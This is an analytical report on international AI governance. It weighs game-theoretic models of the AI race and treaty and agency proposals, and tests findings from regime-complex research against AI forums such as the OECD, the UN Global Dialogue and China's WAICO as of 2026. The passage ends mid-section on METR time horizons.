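Game theorists distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, although the two look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and defects only out of distrust.

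A blog essay, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that climate change begins as a prisoner's dilemma and turns into a stag hunt, while the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, stays a prisoner's dilemma. It ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for player A, player B and humanity, in that order:

| What the players do | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AGI, at any horizon |
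|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| A holds back, B goes ahead | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |
| Both go ahead | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

Suppose A cuts its emissions. In the short term, B gets 4 by polluting and 3 by cutting, so it pollutes. In the long term, B gets 3 by polluting and 4 by cutting, so it cuts, and diplomats only have to build enough trust for both players to cut. The two AGI players face the same payoffs as in the short-term climate case, but theirs never change. The argument therefore depends entirely on why the climate payoffs would change and the AGI payoffs would not.

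The essay gives three reasons for thinking AI needs a different model. First, a lead in AI may compound, whereas environmental damage reduces what a defector can gain. Second, states deal with each other repeatedly over decades and can punish defection, but the first to build AGI might lock in its position. Third, a rival's lead or a failure in its safety work is mostly hidden, unlike a collapsing fishery or a worsening climate.

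The claim about climate is too optimistic. Worse damage makes a stable climate more valuable to everyone, but each country still receives only a small share of the benefit of its own emissions cuts, so it can keep free riding even when the harm is obvious. Three decades of climate conferences have not removed that incentive. Climate change has, however, given states time and many chances to revise weak commitments.

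The claim about AI assumes that the winner of the race can keep the prize. As the essay concedes, the prize is worth 4 only if the winner can control what it has built, and racing leaves less time to learn how. A player that expects to lose control would rank racing while others hold back much lower, which would make the game a stag hunt after all.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, is a stag hunt (they call it a "trust dilemma"). In their view, a state has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But losing control of a system that powerful would be catastrophic, and nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack its data centres before it was finished. The belief that makes racing attractive therefore also implies that it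 is extremely dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the first country to build AGI may be less likely to gain a decisive advantage than people assume.

A shared danger does not always deter, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the payoff to the first player that deploys AGI as

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

where V is the economic value of AGI, S the share left for the other player, π the probability that the system is aligned with its makers' aims, D the cost of a global catastrophe and I the investment. Take a winner-takes-all race (S = 0), ignore I, and set π at 85%. Deploying then beats a world in which nobody deploys unless the catastrophe would cost more than about 5.7 times what AGI is worth. If the rival is going to deploy anyway and would run the same risk, D falls on both players either way and drops out of the comparison. However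 terrible the catastrophe, it restrains a player only if that player thinks its own restraint will affect what the other does.

Two models from 2026 describe when restraint can hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing, and sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. When the states are level and the harm from losing control seems small relative to the benefit of winning, both race. When that harm seems very large, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. The intermediate cases include a stag hunt, in which each state will pause only if it expects the other to, and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

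Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop developing AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top development speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose both firms start level with safety research, and each firm's profits grow at a yearly rate m when both develop at full speed. The firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − g)m. If racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the break-even risk is about 5% a year.

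That would be good for the two firms jointly, but their behavior depends on how high the risk is. Joint pacing cannot last when the risk is low, and racing stops being stable when the risk is high. At intermediate risk both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

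So AI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma only if the players think catastrophe is unlikely or minor compared with the prize, expect a single decisive round, and cannot watch each other closely. The first condition is very hard to settle. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, points out that the odds of doom quoted by AI leaders, often 10% to 25%, express personal confidence, since there are no past cases to calculate a frequency from. Two careful governments could put different numbers into the same model, and one would see a race it has to win while the other saw a stag hunt. Decades of measurement have narrowed disagreements of this kind in climate science.

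### Treaties and agencies for the most dangerous systems

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law already obliges states to address the threat from AI, notes that a prisoner's dilemma is hardest to escape when no third party can enforce a deal. People who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma tend to look for an enforcer, or at least for binding rules.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. After the 2024 summit in Seoul, Robinson issued a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, calling for binding rules agreed by all countries because she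 thought voluntary deals between companies and a few nations were not enough. But their two precedents bind governments to different degrees. Nuclear inspectors check declared materials under binding agreements, while the World Health Organization has little power to compel governments.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants to prohibit superintelligence outright. He argues that all governments should be able to agree to this in principle, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control (Browne 2026). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly with the support of more than 300 prominent figures, proposes international limits on unacceptable risks.

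The fullest recent treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. (This is David Abecassis, not the diplomat Adrien Abecassis.) The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and the agreement would work through four kinds of control:

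- Training limits: developers could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and would need approval and monitoring above 10²².
- Chip tracking: governments would find existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and keep in monitored facilities any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Research limits: states would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
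- Enforcement: members would start with export controls and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a project directly.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would strictly limit training. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, each took four or five times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow.

The ban on research is the most contentious part of the treaty, but a limit on computation alone would soon fail. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could match one that the treaty prohibits today.

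They also explain why partial membership would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. They do not think governments can wait and pause later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and more chips spread around the world every year. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest reaching one in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

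*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes something much milder. Its International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build expertise. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, including Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states, could set it up without waiting for the United States and China. Such an agency could fit comfortably inside a regime complex as its strongest technical body.

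### What a central body would gain and lose

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to assess whether AI should have a central institution at all.

A central body has the advantage of more influence over states and rival organisations, and it can prevent treaties from working against each other. For almost three decades, for instance, the Montreal Protocol encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, warming gases that it now phases down. Centralisation is also more efficient, because one organisation needs only one secretariat and one team of scarce machine-learning experts, and poorer states and campaign groups can afford to attend its meetings.

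Central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, but the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Central bodies can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one institution to capture, and if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. An agreement can also seldom have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up most binding obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

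Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either a central body or a fragmented system. Frustrated campaigners won a landmine ban by moving the issue to a new forum, and scattered trade agreements coalesced into the WTO, though this took decades. A well-designed central body for a coherent set of AI issues could help, but states might lock in a bad one, which would block better efforts for years and be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advise watching whether existing institutions coordinate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise. A later version of the study, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same trade-offs to machines that could outperform people at every task and gives the same advice.

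The recent proposals make opposite trade-offs between breadth and depth. The superintelligence treaty starts with very strict rules and two members, and relies on their influence to bring in other countries. The Chesterman and Hall agency could begin with many members, but it might include neither of the two countries that matter most. The greater worry for the treaty is that it is brittle, since a single breakthrough in algorithms could make its limits obsolete. Letting a small council revise the thresholds helps, but gives two rivals a veto over every revision. Cihon and colleagues raise a doubt that applies to both proposals: if the real obstacle is that powerful states do not want rules, a new organisation only adds complexity.

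### Why nuclear weapons may be a poor model too

Many proposals for a central body use the IAEA as a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons against this. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, nuclear programmes need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from others, while AI has no equivalent input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China in large numbers, competitors can learn to make them, and anyone can copy a trained model. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

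These objections are strongest against a scheme to control AI in general. The article itself acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, which is the case the treaty is meant to address. The objection about inputs is harder to answer, because the treaty depends on finding and monitoring chips. The treaty's drafters reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. That is true for now, but they expect it to become less true the longer the treaty is delayed.

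The nuclear comparison can also make AI look easier to govern than it is. *Why AGI is not like climate change* lists conditions that helped stabilise nuclear rivalry and may be missing for AI: the ability to retaliate after a first strike, tests that instruments can detect from far away, and decades in which to negotiate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that leading in AI brings a country prestige, so restraint can look like weakness. AI Frontiers instead favours copying the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications, and working through existing institutions. That is close to what Klein and Patrick recommend, so rejecting the nuclear model can lead back to a regime complex.

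### Whether lasting rules will need a crisis

Both a central treaty and a strong regime complex depend on governments acting before they are forced to. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that governments will. They found that the United States had no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement, that China could not accept outside access to its companies' models, and that other countries were keener to obtain the technology than to restrain it. Better summits and clearer principles would not change those interests, but a crisis might, because it makes inaction more damaging and weakens those who would otherwise veto action.

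Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. They argue that four things decide how well a crisis turns into governance: whether people see it as a shared threat, whether someone has the recognised authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' incentives stay aligned afterwards. The financial crisis did well on all four. It hit every major economy at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and the G20 were already in place. Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim that crises reliably produce good governance, because poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules and the response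 to COVID-19 was disjointed.

They advise governments to prepare by drafting treaties, with agreed red lines, that can be adopted quickly, giving national AI security institutes formal duties in a crisis, and building private channels between rivals. Chatham House suggests leaving enforcement and burden-sharing until a treaty is about to enter into force, which makes drafting easier but postpones the questions states disagree on most.

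An AI disaster might end cooperation instead of starting it if it hurt one power far more than another or looked like an attack by a rival. The Chatham House argument also depends on a first disaster that is large enough to shock governments and small enough to survive. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called waiting to govern until after catastrophe "surrender", and Chesterman and Hall say that a world that waits for the first crisis will already have failed. Neither criticism is quite fair to Chatham House, which forecasts when governments will act and offers a plan for being ready.

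The forecast may also be too pessimistic. In September 2026, although no such crisis had occurred, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These calls are not binding, but they suggest that beliefs about the danger can change on evidence short of a disaster.

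### Where the two sides part

Defenders of a regime complex expect to begin with loose commitments and tighten them over the years, but critics doubt there is enough time for this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts speed first among the ways AI is harder to govern than climate. That speed is also a problem for a treaty that takes a decade to enter into force, so the disagreement is about which institutions can revise their rules quickly once they exist.

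They also differ over how to reach private companies. A regime complex would rely heavily on standards, ratings and market pressure. Chatham House doubts that public bodies are equipped for this, because most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves and depend on what developers choose to tell them. The treaty would bypass the companies by controlling the chips they need.

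The treaty also needs a measurable quantity, and its drafters chose training computation. If training computation is a poor measure of danger, inspectors could confirm full compliance while the risk kept rising. Supporters of a regime complex also need a measure to compare countries' pledges, but they can begin work on shared principles and reporting without one.

Defenders of a regime complex expect civilian rules to advance even while collective security, which Klein and Patrick rank as the hardest function, lags. Critics reply that governments will not accept limits on a technology that might decide a war unless they can verify that rivals accept them too, and that this applies to the leading civilian models as much as to weapons.

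The deepest disagreement is over whether harm from AI adds up across developers, as emissions do across countries, or whether the least careful project anywhere could do irreversible damage by itself. If it could, a patchwork of rules would offer little protection.

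## Whether AI forums behave as the research predicts

Defenders and critics of a regime complex for AI both argue largely from other fields. But AI now has its own international institutions, many created in 2023 or later, and their behaviour can be used to check four of the six findings directly: that complexes form and last where powerful states disagree (Finding 1), that states shop among forums in a way that tends to favour the powerful (Finding 3), that overlapping bodies can come to divide the work (Finding 4), and that the strongest institution constrains the others (Finding 5).

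### The main forums in December 2026

| Forum | Who takes part | Main product | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, including the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Mostly rich democracies, with some others in GPAI | AI principles (2019), policy data and advice | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Code of conduct for developers (2023) and a reporting framework | Voluntary |
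| UNESCO | 193 states at adoption | Recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | None |
| Council of Europe | European states and some outside signatories | Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Declarations and company commitments | Voluntary |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies, including those of the United States, Canada, France and the EU | Technical cooperation on testing | None |
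| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Co-chairs' summary (2026) | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, led by China | Founding agreement (2026) | A treaty, which members are starting to ratify |

Only two of these forums have produced a treaty about AI. One is the Council of Europe, and the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the text of its convention as part of a proposal that the EU become a party. The other is WAICO, whose agreement mainly sets up an organisation. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards for European bodies, describes a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The G7's code and the summits' declarations are not binding.

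The UN's forum has the widest attendance. The General Assembly set it up to follow the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, according to the OECD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants attended its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes, including unequal access to AI, human rights and child protection. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

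The table leaves out much regional activity. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists many examples, including a continental strategy that the African Union issued in July 2024 and a declaration from an African AI summit in Kigali in April 2025. The report describes its list as incomplete.

### What the mapping studies count

Several groups have tried to map AI governance, and their totals differ by a factor of almost twenty. ASPI, an Australian think tank, collected 52 initiatives and documents from international bodies, governments and industry, and labelled each by type and whether it is binding. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* draws on a database of 734 initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted a way of sorting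 more than 950 documents by the risks they cover, the actors they address and the industries they affect.

These totals mostly reflect what each group chose to count. A national strategy and a UN resolution each add one to a list of documents, although only the resolution is evidence about international institutions. A thousand documents could also come from one hierarchy or from a thousand unconnected bodies, so a researcher has to look at the links between institutions to identify a regime complex.

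Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, uses a new dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*. He describes the complex by its scale (roughly, how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ), density (how closely they overlap) and hierarchy (whether some rank above others). No central regulator emerged in those years, but a variety of young and partly overlapping arrangements did, which fits Raustiala and Victor's definition of a regime complex. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) goes on to compare AI with other cross-border issues.

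Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly with Microsoft, offers three mapping tools meant for the people who write and follow the rules. The "Stack" sorts instruments from abstract declarations at the top, through legislation, to technical standards at the bottom. The "Map" plots those layers against subjects such as transparency, so readers can spot gaps where cells are empty and possible duplication where they are crowded. "Anchors and Hooks" traces which instruments build on which. One worked example uses the G7's voluntary reporting framework as the anchor and links it to rules and standards elsewhere. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes the tools as an attempt to make a fast-growing field more coherent.

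The Map takes its subjects from the OECD's principles and an American risk framework. That is sensible for a company in Europe or the United States, but it could obscure work that those two documents cover only lightly, such as supplying computing power to poor countries. China's new organisation puts this work first.

### Finding 1: Disagreement prevented a single regime

The broad facts fit Finding 1, since the most powerful states want different things and no comprehensive regime exists. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), US Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the priority was to win the AI race. A year later, in New Delhi, the US delegation promoted the worldwide use of American chips and software. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stressed each state's sovereignty over AI and a leading role for the UN.

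Given the risk of circularity, a fit of this kind is weak evidence. A better test is whether states with similar interests merge their institutions while states with different interests create new ones. The history of GPAI allows a rough version of this test. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it in the G7 in 2019. The talks then moved to the OECD, as Cihon and colleagues recount. The United States later changed its mind, partly because it saw the partnership as a way to limit China's influence, and GPAI opened in June 2020 with 15 members.

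GPAI has since merged with the OECD's own AI work under a single name, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), an OECD official presented the merger at a UN internet forum in June 2025 as part of a push for more inclusive cooperation. As Finding 1 predicts, a group of mostly like-minded states cut the number of bodies by one, and China, which was outside the group, founded another.

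The summit series fits the research's predictions less well. Britain, South Korea and France all belong to the OECD and wanted broadly similar things from AI governance, yet they built a new series of meetings next to the forums they already had. A host gains prestige and a chance to set the agenda. The French organisers, for example, replaced Bletchley's theme of safety with one of action (de Roucy-Rochegonde, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, 2025). Disagreement among great powers explains why no forum has become comprehensive, but there are so many forums partly because a new one is easy to set up.

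Finding 1 therefore carries over to AI as far as the formation of a complex is concerned. Its claim that complexes last remains untested.

### Finding 3: How China created a forum

Cihon and colleagues distinguish four kinds of forum shopping: moving an issue to another venue, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working across several to make them compete. They note that the United States has led most of the successful cases. When developing countries wanted a UN trade and development body to handle intellectual property, rich states pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later into the WTO, over those countries' protests.

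The United States has recently been leaving international forums on AI and the internet more than creating them. Basu reports that at the start of 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills. China has been creating new forums, and WAICO is the best-documented example.

China first worked through the UN, where the General Assembly in 2024 adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with development and national sovereignty. The resolution had been put forward by a "group of friends" of about eighty countries and UN bodies, co-chaired by China and Zambia. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement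 on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Others, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China had become the first of them to approve the agreement.

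WAICO's advantages for China are fairly clear. It has its headquarters in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. No Western country is among the founders, and India's World expects none to join. Basu predicted that China would use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. This would be regime shifting in Alter and Meunier's sense, as in the dispute over drug patents. The weaker side shifted regimes in that dispute, however, whereas China, WAICO's sponsor, is one of the two leading AI powers.

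It is harder to tell whether the weaker members, which started from a poor position, have gained. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that developing countries fear they may never catch up. Most of WAICO's members had no seat in the OECD or the G7, where the early principles took shape, but they now have a seat in an organisation that puts training and access to AI first. Asia Times argues that an invitation to help write rules is worth something to countries that have mostly had to accept other people's, even if China's interests shape the invitation.

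The material gains so far are small. According to Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. Even if only the 37 founders other than China shared them, each would get about 27 a year.

Membership could also bring losses. Basu argues that China would probably keep control over the technology it supplies, and that a Chinese language model might censor political content wherever people use it. A government that wants more control over speech might count that censorship as a benefit, even if its citizens lost by it. SESEC sees a risk that members will adopt standards led by China, since most have little technical capacity of their own. In August it also reported that WAICO's leadership and governance were unsettled, so it is still unclear how much influence a small member will have.

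Basu also wrote, in May 2026, that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. Two months later 29 countries signed up to one of them, WAICO, though not all were developing countries. Basu's broader claim may still hold, because joining an organisation for training and trade in AI does not commit a country to China's view of how states should control information. Brazil, for example, had joined GPAI in 2020 before it helped to found WAICO.

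Such a country could benefit from belonging to both if the two camps compete for partners. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes a G20 ministers' statement of 2 September on emerging technologies as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO. That may read too much into the statement, because China's representatives also agreed to it. Benvenisti and Downs expected multiple forums to divide weak states, and gave less attention to the possibility that these states would benefit from having more than one forum if the major powers competed for them.

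Finding 3 depends on forums making decisions that states value, which is only weakly true of AI forums. A state that chose the WTO for a patent dispute could win a ruling backed by sanctions, whereas a state that chooses an AI forum gains some publicity, influence over an agenda and perhaps some aid. States clearly do shop among AI forums, and those that have founded or left them are mostly powerful. The weaker states in WAICO have gained a little access and have not yet given up anything they held elsewhere. The claim that shopping favours the powerful is so far unproven for AI, and it will matter more if any of these forums starts to make binding rules.

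### Finding 4: Three questions about conflict, coordination and gaps

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues proposed regular monitoring of the AI complex for conflict, coordination and what they label "catalyst". Monitors would ask how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to complement each other, and whether the complex organises itself to fill gaps. The researchers suggested surveying experts and practitioners, analysing which institutions cite which, and using language software to detect contradictions between texts. They also suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the results.

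International AI rules differ more than the small number of direct clashes suggests. Such clashes are rare largely because few of the rules are binding, and two voluntary declarations can differ for years without anyone having to choose between them. Shared words also often hide the differences. Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital rights group, observed that "safety" at the British summit referred to advanced systems escaping human control, while for Partnership on AI it meant harms already happening, such as discrimination and surveillance. Software that compared the texts might well miss this difference.

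The Western-led bodies do coordinate. The OECD operates the reporting framework that the G7 created, so the G7 supplies political backing and the OECD supplies technical staff. The OECD (2026) also sent the Global Dialogue advice on making national approaches compatible, as it had done for the UN's advisory body on AI in 2024. Gehring and Faude described this kind of specialisation, and it appeared first in technical work, as expected.

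*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) recommended extending such networks instead of consolidating them. Eleven months later, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) still found global and regional coordination limited and uneven. The UN has trouble coordinating even its own processes. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a UN review of internet policy in December 2025 called on related processes, including the Global Dialogue, not to duplicate each other's work, but nobody yet knew how this would happen in practice. In May 2026, a European forum proposed starting with liaisons who could attend but not vote.

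Coordination requires bodies to share many members (finding 4), which helps to explain why it works in some places and not others. Nearly all the G7's members also belong to the OECD, so one government often pays for both and can tell both to stop duplicating work. But none of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists belongs to the G7 or the OECD, although Brazil and Indonesia have applied to join the OECD. Hardly any government therefore has a direct interest in making WAICO and the OECD coordinate. Two of the 37, Serbia and Georgia, do belong to the Council of Europe.

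WAICO concentrates on training and matching suppliers with users, and the OECD on principles and policy advice. This is better described as separation than as specialisation in Gehring and Faude's sense, which requires each body to have adjusted to the other. There is no sign of this yet. Meanwhile, WAICO, China's group of friends at the UN and the Global Dialogue all work on the lack of AI skills and equipment in developing countries. If WAICO and the UN start to share that work over the next few years, that would be good evidence that Finding 4 extends beyond the Western bodies, because nearly all of WAICO's members also belong to the UN.

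Cihon and colleagues named two areas that international law did not clearly cover in 2020: AI in cyberwarfare, and machines that can do every task better than people. Governments have since created a UN scientific panel, a network of safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and a formal dialogue between the United States and China with a channel for emergencies (discussed in Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*). The complex has thus been quite good at creating places to discuss neglected problems, but none of these additions obliges a state to act in either area.

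So Finding 4 holds for AI among bodies with overlapping members and on technical matters. Its main condition is not met between the Western and the Chinese-led institutions.

### Finding 5: No AI body has the WTO's pull

If an AI body had as much influence over other forums as the WTO had over environmental treaties, those forums would drop or rewrite measures to avoid conflicting with it.

Of the AI forums, the OECD has the strongest claim to influence. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles that drew on the OECD's, and GPAI committed itself to the same principles. Even Partnership on AI's map uses them as a framework. But this influence comes from a text that others find convenient to copy. The OECD would take no action against a plan, so nobody abandons one for fear of its response.

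The Council of Europe convention has more legal force but little more power to compel compliance. Parties settle disputes about it through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so a state that breaks it faces no equivalent of tariffs. The EU's AI Act carries heavy penalties, but it is the law of one jurisdiction rather than an international forum. De Roucy-Rochegonde says it is meant to be a global benchmark. If other countries follow it, they will do so because companies want access to the European market.

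The WTO, though outside the AI complex, might come closer to what the research predicts. A country that kept foreign models out of its market for safety reasons could face a WTO complaint, and people drafting an AI agreement might anticipate this, as the drafters of environmental treaties did. But the WTO is a weaker threat than in the 1990s because its appeal court is empty, and governments that already regard AI as a security matter would probably invoke the security exception.

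Finding 5 does not describe AI at present, because no AI body has stronger enforcement than the rest. This is consistent with the finding, which does not claim that every complex has a dominant institution. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the WTO may have owed its strength to American support and may only have reflected power that already existed. If so, an AI body would gain comparable influence only if the leading AI states wanted it to, and the United States and China are backing different institutions.

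### What a record of a few years cannot show

The trade regime took 48 years to get from the GATT in 1947 to the WTO in 1995, and Cihon and colleagues note that forum shopping and inaction prevailed for many of those years. The OECD's principles are seven years old, the summit series is three, and WAICO is less than five months old.

The lack of a merger among AI forums so far is therefore weak evidence that they won't merge. Suppose, very crudely, that each year after 1947 had the same one-in-48 chance of producing something like the WTO. The probability of no such body appearing would have been about 94% over the first three years and about 86% over the first seven. An observer in 1950 would have seen the United States give up on the planned International Trade Organization, and could easily have concluded that strong trade rules had no future.

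Some findings take longer to test than others. A few years are enough to see that states create new bodies and shop among them, so the first half of Finding 1 and the weaker part of Finding 3 already have some support. Who gains from this shopping cannot be judged until the forums make decisions that leave someone worse off. Specialisation develops through repeated dealings, and a dominant institution takes longer still to emerge. Hardly any of the AI forums has yet faced a real test, such as a serious accident or an open breach of an agreement by a major power.

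The trade case has a selection problem too. People study the path from the GATT to the WTO because it produced a stronger institution, while many international bodies have stayed weak for just as long without attracting attention. The GATT also started with specific, binding tariff cuts that could benefit its members immediately. AI forums started with principles, and the history of trade gives little reason to think that time alone turns principles into obligations.

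## Whether institutions can adapt as fast as AI capabilities change

The GATT had almost half a century to grow into the WTO. AI institutions may have much less time, because models change considerably from year to year. This could undermine one half of Finding 2, that regime complexes adapt over time. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment expect a regime complex to let regulation evolve in response to innovation, partly because narrow coalitions can move faster than bodies with wide membership. Keohane and Victor made the weaker claim that one part of a complex can change while the others stay the same. Neither claim establishes whether any part can change fast enough for AI.

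### How long agreements have taken

The negotiations that Cihon and colleagues compared ranged from 8 months for the 19 countries of the 1947 tariff round to 91 months for the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol's three years of talks fell in between. (The eight further years they count before it took effect were really a little over seven, from December 1997 to February 2005.)

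The number of parties explains only part of these delays. The Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property, and it created the WTO. Kyoto's longest delay came after governments had agreed on the text. The protocol could take effect only after industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. When the United States refused, the other parties had to wait for Russia to ratify. An AI treaty with a similar rule would depend even more on one or two states, since so few develop the most capable models.

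Cihon and colleagues add two reasons to expect slow talks on AI. Central rules for a new technology are hard to agree on when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and when companies know more about the technology than governments do. Both are true of AI. Ratification can be quick, though. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than 16 months after states adopted it in September 1987.

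### How far AI could move during a negotiation

A common measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI model on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

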